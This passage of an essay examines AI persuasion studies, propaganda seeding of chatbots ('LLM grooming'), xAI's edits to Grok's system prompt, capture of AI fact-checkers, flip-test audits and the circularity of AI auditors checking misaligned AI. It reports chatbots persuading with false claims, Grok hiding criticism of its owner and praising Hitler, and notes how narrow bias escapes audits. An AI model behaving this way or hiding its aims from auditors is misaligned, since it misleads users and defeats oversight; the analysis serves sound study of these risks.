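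Two other results suggest that the truth has an advantage. In the first experiment, 16 percent of participants moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for it. In the last experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. The share who would post in favor of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after the AI debunked it. When the AI promoted the theory, that share rose by at most 9 points, and the increase was not statistically significant for any model. People were apparently more careful about what they would say in public than about what they came to believe.

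Nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted, because the researchers, for ethical reasons, immediately corrected every misled participant with a second AI conversation that rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief then dropped by 19 points, to almost 6 points below where it had started. This shows that a quick, specific correction works, but a real propagandist's audience might wait weeks for one or never get it.

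### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Conspiracy theories are mostly false, but in an ordinary policy dispute both sides can usually cite true facts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The models tried to persuade participants of an assigned position, and the researchers measured how far agreement moved on a 100-point scale compared with a control group.

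Telling AI models to supply facts and evidence raised their persuasive effect from 8.3 points with a basic instruction to 10.6. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values did less well. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Giving the models information about the participant added less than half a point on average, although many people fear that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each person.

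Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, but training made a bigger difference. The researchers had a second model predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most convincing, and sent only that one. This method made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o from 2024. So safeguards on the largest companies' models can't stop a determined propagandist with modest means.

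Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use more information, its accuracy dropped from 78 to 62 percent. They also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive settings:

| | Average setting | Most persuasive settings |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in agreement | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
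| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that are inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives about one false claim per conversation in the average setting and between six and seven in the most persuasive one.

The false claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. This looks inconsistent with the conspiracy experiments, where a ban on falsehoods made a large difference. A likely explanation is that someone arguing for a flat Earth soon runs out of true evidence, while someone arguing for or against a higher minimum wage does not. If so, requiring accuracy protects people best on questions of fact, because on policy questions a manipulator may need only a one-sided selection of true facts.

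### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, a preprint first released in June 2026 and since revised) compared AI with skilled people who had good reason to try hard. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Participants exchanged text messages without being told whether their partner was human.

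| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Coaching did not close the gap. Forty-three of the debaters practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written in their own past conversations. They then made 54 percent more checkable claims but did not become significantly more persuasive.

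The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when it had to write short messages at a human pace. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the restriction, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Because length and speed changed together, the result can't show exactly which of them mattered. It suggests that the AI's advantage came from the quantity of material it could deliver, not from special insight into people.

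Participants couldn't tell accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones. Whether they felt lied to had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. Checking 37 claims at two minutes each would take a reader 74 minutes, about five times as long as the median conversation. An AI fact-checker could do it much faster, which is perhaps the strongest practical reason to want one.

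In the final experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence on average, and the AI by about 21 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions then wore off. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

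### How true evidence can mislead a careful judge

Learning how the other side selects its evidence is not enough to protect people from one-sided evidence, as the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed in "Bayesian Persuasion" (2011). In their example, a prosecutor wants every defendant convicted, although only 30 in 100 are guilty. The judge convicts when guilt is at least 50 percent likely. The prosecutor decides beforehand how to investigate, for instance which laboratory tests to order, and must report the result truthfully.

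Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because 30 percent is below 50. A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor does better with an imperfect one that incriminates all the guilty defendants and also three-sevenths of the innocent ones:

| | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating result | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Exonerating result | 0 | 40 | 40 |

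The judge knows this table and reasons correctly. An incriminating result means the defendant is guilty with probability 30/60, or 50 percent, which is just enough to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants, twice as many as are guilty, without hearing a lie. Thirty of those verdicts are wrong, as many as if the judge had acquitted everybody, so the investigation has not made the judge more accurate.

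The judge's standard of proof limits the share of defendants the prosecutor can get convicted. If the judge convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least t, then at least a share t of the convicted defendants must be guilty. Since only 30 percent of all defendants are guilty, the share convicted can't exceed 0.3/t. With t = 0.5 the limit is 60 percent, and with t = 0.9 it is 33 percent.

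A news feed's ranking rule, or an AI's instructions for summarizing, can play the same role as the prosecutor's choice of tests, because someone sets it in advance and it determines which true items reach the reader. Suppose that 60 of 100 AI systems are safe, and a regulator who relies on AI summaries approves any system that seems at least 70 percent likely to be safe. With complete summaries, the regulator would approve the 60 safe systems. A company that controlled which test results the summaries included could get up to about 86 systems approved (60/0.7), 26 of them unsafe. If the regulator required 90 percent, the company could get only about 67 approved.

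Most readers are worse off than the judge because they don't know the rule. If the prosecutor used a test that incriminated everyone, a judge who mistook every incriminating result for proof would convict all 100 defendants. Publishing the rule helps such readers, but the example shows that it still leaves a lot of room for selection.

A second investigator with the opposite interest helps more. If the defense can order a perfect test of the 60 incriminated defendants, the 30 innocent ones go free. Likewise, the legislator could ask a second assistant for the strongest evidence that outside tests do not cause delays. This works only if the second assistant can find the 47 missing cases and has no reason of its own to leave them out.

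### Propaganda written for chatbots

A manipulator can influence an assistant's answers without controlling the assistant. Many assistants search the web before they answer, and developers train models on web pages, so anyone can publish text in the hope that an assistant will repeat it. People in the field call this "LLM grooming".

The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a research group, thought the network was aimed more at chatbots than at human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims 33 percent of the time.

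Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok in Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked stories. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), only 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked websites. The researchers explain in Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?* that most of these references debunked the content, and that they appeared mainly in answers to questions that mainstream outlets had barely covered. They conclude that chatbots cite such sites mainly because of "data voids", subjects with few good sources.

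The two results are compatible, as Ridl, a publication about Russia, argues. Propaganda does best on obscure subjects, at least until they attract attention. An audit that asks about a network's own false claims will probably involve data voids more often than a set of broader questions, so neither percentage estimates how often ordinary users see propaganda. The second study was also small. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites research suggesting that hostile states may be deliberately targeting data voids, and Lawfare describes how a story that has spread widely across fringe websites can end up in AI summaries.

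Suppose a propagandist publishes 50 pages on a subject and an assistant picks pages at random. If there are 1,000 reliable pages, about 5 percent of what the assistant reads is propaganda. If there are only five reliable pages, about 91 percent is. Real search engines don't pick at random, but they can't rank good pages first when hardly any exist.

The public often has little reliable information about unreleased AI systems. If the testers' report on a system is confidential, an assistant may find almost nothing about it except 50 blog posts praising it. If a legislator asks about the system, the assistant should say that it has too little evidence to answer.

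### Whether truth has the advantage

One advantage of truth is that good evidence can survive checking. Someone can publish 50 pages about the testers' report but can't easily put a different report on the testers' own website, so tracing a claim to its source favors the honest side. Corrections may also last longer than political persuasion. The debunking effect lasted at least two months, while in the 2025 experiments 36 to 42 percent of the persuasive effect remained after one month. The comparison is loose because the debunking result concerns beliefs about facts and the persuasion result concerns opinions on policy.

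Attackers can produce text with little effort, and nobody requires them to be accurate. Often they only need to raise some doubt, even if they aren't believed. Suppose a legislator is 70 percent sure that an AI company's system has a serious fault, and will vote for outside tests if at least 60 percent sure. The company's allies need to lower the legislator's confidence by only a little over 10 points, which is less than the average shift standard GPT-4o produced in a single conversation. Debunking produces very large changes of mind more often, but that helps little when a small doubt is enough to stop a vote.

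A model that will say whatever its user wants can manipulate people about as well as it can inform them. A model that has to be accurate is better at informing than manipulating, though it can still do much to mislead people through its choice of facts. Which kind people use depends on what developers and operators decide, not on any natural advantage of the truth. The truth has the greatest advantage when a claim has a definite answer in a public source, and the least when the evidence is private or the argument is about policy.

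### What the experiments show about real campaigns

These experiments measure the effect of a conversation on people who sit through it. The researchers paid their participants, who typically spent 14 minutes talking in the comparison with debaters and canvassers. Outside an experiment, voters have other things to do and also hear from the opposing campaign. If a campaign contacted a million voters and 1 percent of them stayed for a full conversation and moved by 12.9 points each, the average opinion among the million would move by about 0.13 points. With the decay that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, about 0.02 points would remain several months later.

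Experiments with strangers in a text chat also provide little evidence about messages from friends or meetings in person. Repetition could make the effects larger, but nobody has yet tested whether the effects of many conversations over a year add up or whether people get tired of them. A label would not be much protection, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which telling people that AI had written a message did not make it less persuasive.

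An outside campaign's hardest task is getting people to talk to its chatbot. A company doesn't have that problem if people already consult its assistant every day. It could decide which positions its model will argue for, which would give it influence even if every campaign had equal access to the model.

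## Who controls the tools, and designs meant to resist capture

A company can change what its chatbot tells the people who consult it every day by editing a few lines of text. xAI did this several times in 2025 with Grok, the chatbot that X users ask to check posts and that now drafts many of X's community notes. The case for epistemic tools depends on the assumption that the people who control them won't skew them to serve their own interests, and Grok's history gives reasons to doubt this.

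### Capture, error and open partisanship

Capture means that an owner, a government or an outside group makes a tool serve its own interests while the tool still passes as neutral. Suppose a legislator asks an AI fact-checker whether outside testers found faults in an AI company's system, and it wrongly answers that they found none. If the software misread a table in the testers' report, this is an error. If an industry association runs the checker under its own name, the answer may be partisan, but the legislator knows whose view it is and can discount it. It is capture if the company has arranged for the checker to skip sources critical of it while the checker's website still promises impartial answers.

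Honest errors tend to fall on both sides. If a checker makes 20 mistakes about the company, and each is equally likely to favor or hurt it, the probability that at least 19 favor it is about 1 in 50,000. Such a pattern would show bias but not intent, because a model can pick up a slant from its training data. To establish capture, investigators would also need evidence that somebody introduced the bias, or noticed it and kept it because it was useful.

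Four kinds of actor can threaten a tool. Its owner can rewrite its instructions or retrain it. A government can pass laws about its answers, or make demands as a large customer. Outsiders with no authority over the tool can flood the web pages it reads or the ratings it counts, as the Telegram subscribers did when they voted down a community note. The supplier of the underlying model can pass on its own slant, even if the tool's owner is honest. Mantic, for example, adapts models from other laboratories to make its forecasts, according to CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026).

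### How xAI changed Grok's instructions

An operator controls a chatbot partly through its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. Editing the prompt can change the chatbot's answers quickly, without retraining.

In February 2025, X users noticed a new instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore all sources that say Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation. Musk owns xAI, which makes Grok. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone. He said that Musk had not been involved, that xAI had reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out, and that this showed the value of letting users see the prompts. But the prompt also contained an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin described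 that instruction as a precaution against accidentally including the prompt in answers, according to *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (The Decoder, 2025).

In May, Grok spent several hours bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa with people who had asked about other things. When one user asked why, it replied that its creators had instructed it to, SpaceDaily reported. A chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but xAI then confirmed that an employee had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company called this an "unauthorized modification" (Newsday, 2025). The employee had bypassed xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised stricter checks and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also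 promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change.

The changes in July were more openly political. In June, Grok had said that violence from right-wing Americans tends to be deadlier, a claim that several studies support. Musk accused it of repeating the established media and promised a fix. In early July, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes an answer in which Grok said that electing more Democrats would be detrimental and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

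Late on 7 July, xAI released an update that xAI later said had unexpectedly brought back old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours, and around this time Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said the bot had been too compliant with users' requests, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI apologized, removed the old instructions and published a new prompt. Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes for Grok’s antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). He blamed "garbage" in the underlying model.

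The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* and WUSF (2025) give examples of how the answers changed:

| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has the American left or right been more violent since 2016? | No answer without neutral statistics (May) | The left, by number of incidents (July) |
| How many genders are there? | Potentially infinitely many (8 July) | Two (11 July) |
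| What is the greatest threat to Western civilization? | Misinformation and disinformation | Low fertility rates, after Musk promised to fix the answer "by morning" |

The first two examples come from a New York Times test in which reporters gave Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, using the different prompts that xAI had written over time. This method isolates the effect of the prompts because reporters can keep the model and the questions the same. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). A business version that runs without xAI's public prompts gave more neutral answers,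 similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

The overall shift is less clear than the individual examples. If 21 answers moved right and 14 moved left, chance alone would produce an imbalance at least that large about three times in ten. But the answers on particular subjects evidently changed with the prompt, so xAI's instructions had an effect, even if they did not give Musk full control. AI researcher Matthew Guzdial says in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About White Genocide* that it isn't easy to make a language model spread one person's ideology quickly. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that Grok had often contradicted Musk, including on immigration.

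### Whether this was capture

The February instruction fits the definition of capture best. It hid criticism of Musk, xAI's owner, while he was promoting Grok as "maximally truth-seeking". If Babuschkin's account is correct, Musk didn't order the change, but a single employee was able to make it for everyone who used Grok.

The July changes are harder to classify. Musk's supporters can argue that Grok had absorbed a left-wing bias and that he was correcting it. The Times's test can't settle this, because many of its questions concern opinions. Even the question about violence has no single answer, since one side could commit more attacks while the other kills more people. Both of Grok's statements might be true, but each alone gives a very different impression. xAI had also published the prompt, which makes the changes more like open partisanship. But few people who asked Grok a question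 on X are likely to have read it, and xAI still described the chatbot as politically neutral.

The published prompts were not a complete record either. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison found that a sentence xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts was missing from the history of its published prompts. xAI was updating the collection by hand, and Willison recommended that it publish each new prompt automatically. In late October 2025, xAI's GitHub page showed that the published prompts had last been updated on 2 September. Outsiders could not tell whether xAI had changed the prompts Grok was using since then.

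In another case, users discovered that Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts before answering political questions, although nobody had asked it to. *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions* reports that the developer Jeremy Howard and others confirmed the pattern, and that xAI then changed the prompt. People noticed all of these changes because they left a suspicious line in the prompt or caused strange answers. A subtler change, such as making Grok cite one newspaper slightly less often, could easily have gone unnoticed.

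xAI extended Grok's role in October 2025 with Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that opened with about 885,000 articles. Grok writes the articles, and readers can suggest corrections but can't edit the text themselves. On Wikipedia, by contrast, volunteers make the edits and anyone can look up who changed what. In January 2026, The Guardian reported that ChatGPT had cited Grokipedia in several of its answers. A citation doesn't show that an answer is wrong, but it does show how a slant in one company's product could reach the users of another.

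### What governments demand of AI answers

Owners also answer to governments. China has regulated the content of generative AI since August 2023 through its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. US President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025.

| | China's measures | US order |
|---|---|---|
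| Tools covered | Generative AI services for the public in mainland China | Language models that federal agencies buy |
| Demands on content | Uphold "core socialist values" and produce nothing that incites subversion of state power | Seek the truth and remain ideologically neutral |
| What companies must show | A security assessment and a filing with the regulator, if the service can influence public opinion | Documents such as system prompts, specifications or evaluations |
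| Main penalty | Regulators can order changes or suspend the service | The agency can end the contract and charge the company for removing the system |

China's rules reach much further into public life, because they apply to what every citizen can ask. A 2024 technical standard requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 percent of a set of permitted ones. The 5 percent limit discourages developers from making a model that refuses anything remotely political. Users can tell from a refusal that something is missing, but they may never notice if the model gives a fluent answer that leaves out the same facts.

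The US order restricts only what companies sell to the federal government. It allows partisan judgments if the user asks for them or can readily see them, which is close to the distinction between open partisanship and capture. But the order's example of ideological dogma is "diversity, equity and inclusion", a position associated with one side of American politics, and officials decide whether a model is neutral enough to buy. If a company finds it cheaper to maintain one model than two, it may try to keep its federal contracts by changing the answers that all its customers receive.

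Governments that buy an AI model can also import its developer's values. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues compare frontier AI with SWIFT, the messaging network for international bank payments. A country that loses access to SWIFT knows it is being pressured, but a ministry that uses a foreign AI system to summarize policy options may never notice that the developer's rules influence which arguments the system treats as legitimate. This can happen even when the model works as its developer intended. The risk is greatest for governments that lack the skills to customize what they buy.

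### Trust lock-in

A tool can keep undeserved trust because it is already widely used. This trust lock-in can start with an owner who has a hidden agenda, but Forethought considers it more likely to start when a mediocre tool arrives early and commercial incentives lead it to praise itself and disparage its rivals.

Suppose a legislator uses assistant A and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a new assistant, B, is more accurate. The legislator asks A to compare the two, and A rates B as less accurate. If the legislator believes that A's comparisons are right 90 percent of the time, the odds that B is better fall from 1.5 to 1.5 × 0.1/0.9, or about 0.17, which is a probability of 14 percent. A legislator who thought A's comparisons were right only 60 percent of the time would still see an even chance that B is better. The users who trust A most are therefore the least likely to switch,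 whether or not A deserves their trust.

*A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* (Gooen, 2025) is speculative fiction set in 2028, in which the same process divides a whole society. Conservatives, left-wing activists and centrists each have their own AI adviser, while some academics and hedge funds use a more accurate one that is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to. The conservatives' adviser becomes good at making its users distrust the accurate one. All the advisers come to agree on near-term facts, because people can bet on these and see who wins. But the less accurate advisers keep their users by developing worldviews that are very hard to test. The story describes one way that advisers could have a good record on short-term questions and still lock in their users' views on larger ones, but it is not evidence that this will happen.

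Staying out of the market does not prevent lock-in. Forethought points out that some tool will get the first-mover advantage, and that it would be unfortunate if the people most worried about lock-in left that advantage to others.

### Unequal access to good forecasts

An honest and accurate tool could still concentrate power if only a few people can afford it. In September 2026, Mantic raised $25 million after outperforming every human contestant in the summer's Metaculus Cup. One of its investors told CNA that hedge funds and trading firms were particularly eager for its forecasts because they could profit from them immediately. Veniamin Veselovsky, a cofounder of the forecasting company Preseen, also told Hürriyet Daily News that hedge funds were the quickest buyers. His cofounder used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, although one win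 doesn't show how many others tried and lost.

A small forecasting advantage can be worth a lot of money. Early in the Metaculus Cup, Mantic gave Abelardo De La Espriella about a 40 percent chance of winning Colombia's presidential election, compared with a consensus of about 30 percent. Suppose a market had offered a contract at 30 cents that paid $1 if he won. If Mantic's estimate was right, the expected profit would have been 10 cents, or a third of the stake. A fund that often finds such bets can use its profits to buy better forecasts.

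Trading also spreads some of this information. A fund that buys the contract at 30 cents pushes its price up toward 40, and anyone can read the new price for free. But this works only if a market exists. Mantic gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its industry, and nobody outside the company sees them. Mantic declined to name its customers, so critics of the American company may not know it has this advantage.

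A single forecast can be cheap, but continuous monitoring costs much more. A lobbying firm that tracked 1,000 questions and updated each forecast daily, at $3 per update, would spend about $1.1 million a year. According to La Gazette France's *L'IA qui prédit l'avenir, de quoi attirer la finance*, these products will remain too expensive for private individuals at least in the medium term. Still, Preseen would rather sell forecasts than run its own investment fund, because it sees a much larger market among decision-makers than in trading. It therefore has a commercial reason to serve customers other than hedge funds, and a legislature could buy forecasts and publish them.

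### Openness, competition and records

Designers have proposed several protections against capture. Each makes some kinds harder and leaves others possible.

| Design | Mainly protects against | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public code and data | Secret changes by the owner | Slanted models and manipulated inputs |
| Competing providers on a shared protocol | One owner's hold over its users | A slant that the providers' models share |
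| A record of each verdict | Hidden filtering of sources | Sources that the tool never collected |
| Independent evaluation | A general slant from the owner or supplier | Bias on a few rare topics |
| Nonprofit or citizen governance | An owner's pursuit of profit | Pressure from governments, donors and organized groups |
| Funding not tied to engagement | The incentive to flatter users | The funder's own interests |

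The code for Community Notes is public and outsiders can recalculate the scores, so it would be hard for X to secretly require higher scores for notes that criticize Musk. But X can still change the scoring rule, and the published code doesn't include Grok's inner workings.

Suppose that 100 misleading posts praise xAI and another 100 attack it. The AI writer submits notes on 40 of the posts praising the company and 80 of those attacking it, and raters approve 12 percent of the notes in each group. X would then display about five corrections of the praise and ten of the attacks, even though the public algorithm treated every note the same. To detect this, outsiders would need to see the posts where the AI writer decided not to submit a note. Nobody has shown that such a bias exists, but inspecting the open scoring code couldn't rule it out.

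Published system prompts have a similar weakness. When Musk complained about the underlying model, he promised that the next one would be much better. A company can train its political preferences into a model instead of putting them in the prompt, then publish a prompt that shows none of them. Releasing the model's numerical weights lets outsiders run and test it without the company's permission. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also see such open-weight models as a way for governments to escape a supplier's values. However, they note that governments would still depend on a few makers of computing hardware, that buying a ready-made service is easier, and that somebody has to decide whose values go into the adapted model.

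A shared protocol is a set of technical rules that lets different companies' tools work together, as email does. If a browser could display notes from any fact-checking service, a user who lost confidence in one could switch to another without changing browsers. This would weaken trust lock-in and make it harder for a government to control every checker by pressuring one company. But people might pick the service that agrees with them, as they do in Gooen's story. Also, five services that rent the same model could all inherit its slant. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend that public agencies use several suppliers and compare their models' answers to the same questions.

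They also want public institutions to keep a record of each AI decision, including the input, the versions of the model and prompt, the sources it retrieved and how uncertain it was. Such a record would have exposed Grok's February instruction by showing that searches about misinformation returned articles about Musk that Grok left out of its answers. The record could also include a cryptographic fingerprint of the prompt, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. If someone independent of the owner confirmed the fingerprint, readers could check whether the prompt in use was the published one. Investigators can also use records to detect outside manipulation, for example by seeing that an answer relied on a propaganda site. Records can't reliably reveal a model's reasoning, because its written explanation may not match how it reached its answer.

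### Flip tests and their limits

Independent evaluators can test a tool's behavior even if its owner reveals nothing about how it works. Forethought's epistemic virtue evaluations would score AI systems on qualities such as calibration, clarity and resistance to flattery. One test would extract every claim a careful reader could attribute to an answer and check each against sources. Forethought doubts that most people would look up the scores, but journalists might, and developers could use them to improve their models.

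Flip tests are the most direct check for loyalty to an owner. An evaluator writes two prompts identical except for the names. For example, both might say that an AI company learned of two serious faults, repaired one and released its system on time, and ask whether it acted responsibly. In one version the company is the chatbot's owner, and in the other it is a rival. If the chatbot excuses the owner and criticizes the rival, its answers count as favoring the owner. The evaluator should use invented events and tell the chatbot to rely only on the text. Otherwise the chatbot might treat the companies differently because their real safety records differ.

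Suppose an evaluator has 500 pairs in which one company received a kinder answer than the other, and the chatbot's owner was favored in 58 percent of them. An unbiased chatbot would favor each company half the time on average. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/500), or about 2.2 percentage points, so the result is 8/2.2, or about 3.6, standard errors from even. An unbiased chatbot would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about once in 3,000 tests. With 50 pairs, the same 58 percent would be 1.1 standard errors from even and would be weak evidence of bias.

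The test is much worse at finding narrow bias. If a chatbot is biased on only one topic in 1,000 and the evaluator picks 500 prompts at random, the chance of missing that topic is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 percent. Reducing that chance to 5 percent would take about 3,000 prompts. Even then, the evaluator couldn't tell from one suspicious answer whether it was bias or chance. An owner who wanted influence without detection could therefore slant the chatbot's answers on a single topic, such as a pending bill.

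Evaluators can respond by focusing on subjects the owner has a stake in, such as its products, its rivals, investigations into its conduct and laws that would affect it. They could also test 1,000 topics with 100 pairs each. At one to ten cents per answer, the 200,000 answers would cost $2,000 to $20,000. But if they flag every topic whose result would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time, an unbiased chatbot would trigger about 50 false alarms, so they would have to retest the flagged topics with new prompts before accusing anyone.

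A flip test also misses any bias that treats both sides alike. If an AI company trains its chatbot to play down accidents at every AI company, swapping the company names won't change the answers, even though the bias benefits the whole industry. To find this bias, an evaluator would have to compare the chatbot's answers with the facts, or with its answers about accidents in other industries.

### Who runs a tool and who pays for it

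The interests of a tool's builders affect thousands of small design decisions that no audit will examine. Forethought therefore prefers developers whose incentives match the public good, but admits that few organizations have both good incentives and a lot of computing power. As a compromise, it suggests that smaller organizations evaluate richer companies' tools, which would probably cost less than building competing ones.

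A nonprofit has no shareholders who gain from a slanted answer, but it may depend on a few donors, and a government can threaten it as easily as it can threaten a company. Citizens can make some of the decisions instead of the owner. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite experiments in which representative groups of the public wrote the principles for a model's behavior. The resulting models were about as safe as models trained on the developer's principles, and showed less bias. Having the public write the principles makes it harder for an owner to impose its values through them, but the company still trains the model, and somebody has to check that the company followed the principles. Choosing the citizens at random would also make it harder for an organized group to take over the process.

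How a tool is funded also affects its answers. A service that earns more when people spend longer with it has a reason to tell them what they like to hear. Subscriptions, endowments and public grants weaken this incentive, although subscribers can cancel after an unwelcome answer and grant funders may want something in return. Hedge funds pay for accuracy because they lose money on flattering forecasts, but they also profit from knowing things that others don't. A company that depends on hedge funds may build very accurate tools and have little reason to share them, whereas a legislature could pay for the same accuracy and require publication.

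### The objection that no tool is neutral

A skeptic can reply that no design can make a tool neutral, because somebody has to decide which claims to check, which sources to trust and how much certainty to require. The instruction to distrust the media was a political choice, and an instruction to trust it would be one too. Even the version of Grok without xAI's public instructions was neutral only in that its answers resembled those of other chatbots, which may themselves be slanted.

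This is a good argument against claims of perfect neutrality, but capture does not depend on such claims. A fact-checker can state that it prioritizes official statistics, and evaluators can test whether it does so for friends and opponents alike. Users who disagree with that priority can choose another service. A tool that applied the same stated standard to everyone would still favor some views, just as trust in official statistics helps governments that publish misleading ones. But the public could see the standard and argue about it, which Grok's users could not do until somebody noticed the February instruction.

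### The objection that openness helps the wrong people

Openness also has drawbacks. Anyone who knows how Community Notes calculates a score can work out how many ratings a campaign needs to hide a note. A developer can train its model to pass a public test without making the model any fairer. Rivals can copy an open tool, so its builders may struggle to recover their costs. A propagandist can use a good open forecaster to plan a campaign.

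Evaluators and platforms can make manipulation harder by publishing their methods but keeping some of the material secret for a while. An evaluator could hold 10,000 secret flip-test prompts, draw 500 at random each month and publish them afterwards. A company that trained its chatbot on the first 500 would have prepared for only about 25 of the next 500. Forethought suggests changing the evaluation methods from time to time. A platform could publish ratings after a short delay, so that auditors could check the result but attackers could not immediately see the effect of their votes.

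Keeping a tool's code secret gives some protection against outside manipulators but almost none against the owner or a government that can give the owner orders. The owner already knows how the tool works, and a well-funded attacker can learn a lot about a secret algorithm by submitting many posts and watching what happens. A volunteer who wants to check for bias usually can't afford to do that. Copying is harder to prevent, and the risk of it may be a good reason not to release the whole system if the tool could help a campaign of repression. A competitor's copy of a fact-checking tool does little harm to the public, and it gives users an alternative if somebody takes control of the original.

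## The circularity of using AI tools to detect misaligned AI

An open tool with an honest owner can still mislead people if the AI model inside it has aims that nobody intended. Suppose a legislature uses an AI auditor to search the records of a company's new AI system for signs of misalignment, and the auditor reports finding none. If the legislature worries that advanced AI systems may hide their aims, it has some reason to worry about the auditor too.

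### The argument in steps

1. The auditor is itself an AI system.
2. AI systems may be misaligned, so the auditor may be misaligned.
3. The auditor's report counts as evidence only if the auditor is reliable.
4. People establish that the auditor is reliable by checking it with similar AI systems.
5. The legislature therefore has no evidence about the new system that doesn't already assume that some AI system is trustworthy.

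This is epistemic circularity, which means relying on a source to establish its own reliability. The argument is strong, but each of its premises is only partly true.

Some of the AI auditor's work doesn't require AI. An ordinary program can count how often the new system opened a forbidden file, and it has no aims to hide. The auditor may also be much less likely than the new system to be misaligned, for example if it is an older, simpler model that people have used for years. But a simpler auditor may fail to interpret what a more capable system is doing.

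The claim that only a reliable auditor provides evidence, and the claim that only similar AI can check it, need a closer look.

### What is wrong with self-certification

*Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) examines the same difficulty with sight and the other senses. To show that perception is reliable, someone could collect many perceptual beliefs, such as that there is a goldfinch outside the window, and show that most of them were true. But checking whether there was a goldfinch requires somebody to look, either out the window or at a photograph. Anyone who accepts the argument's premises is therefore already trusting perception, even though the argument isn't circular in the ordinary logical sense, because the premises don't include the claim that perception is reliable.

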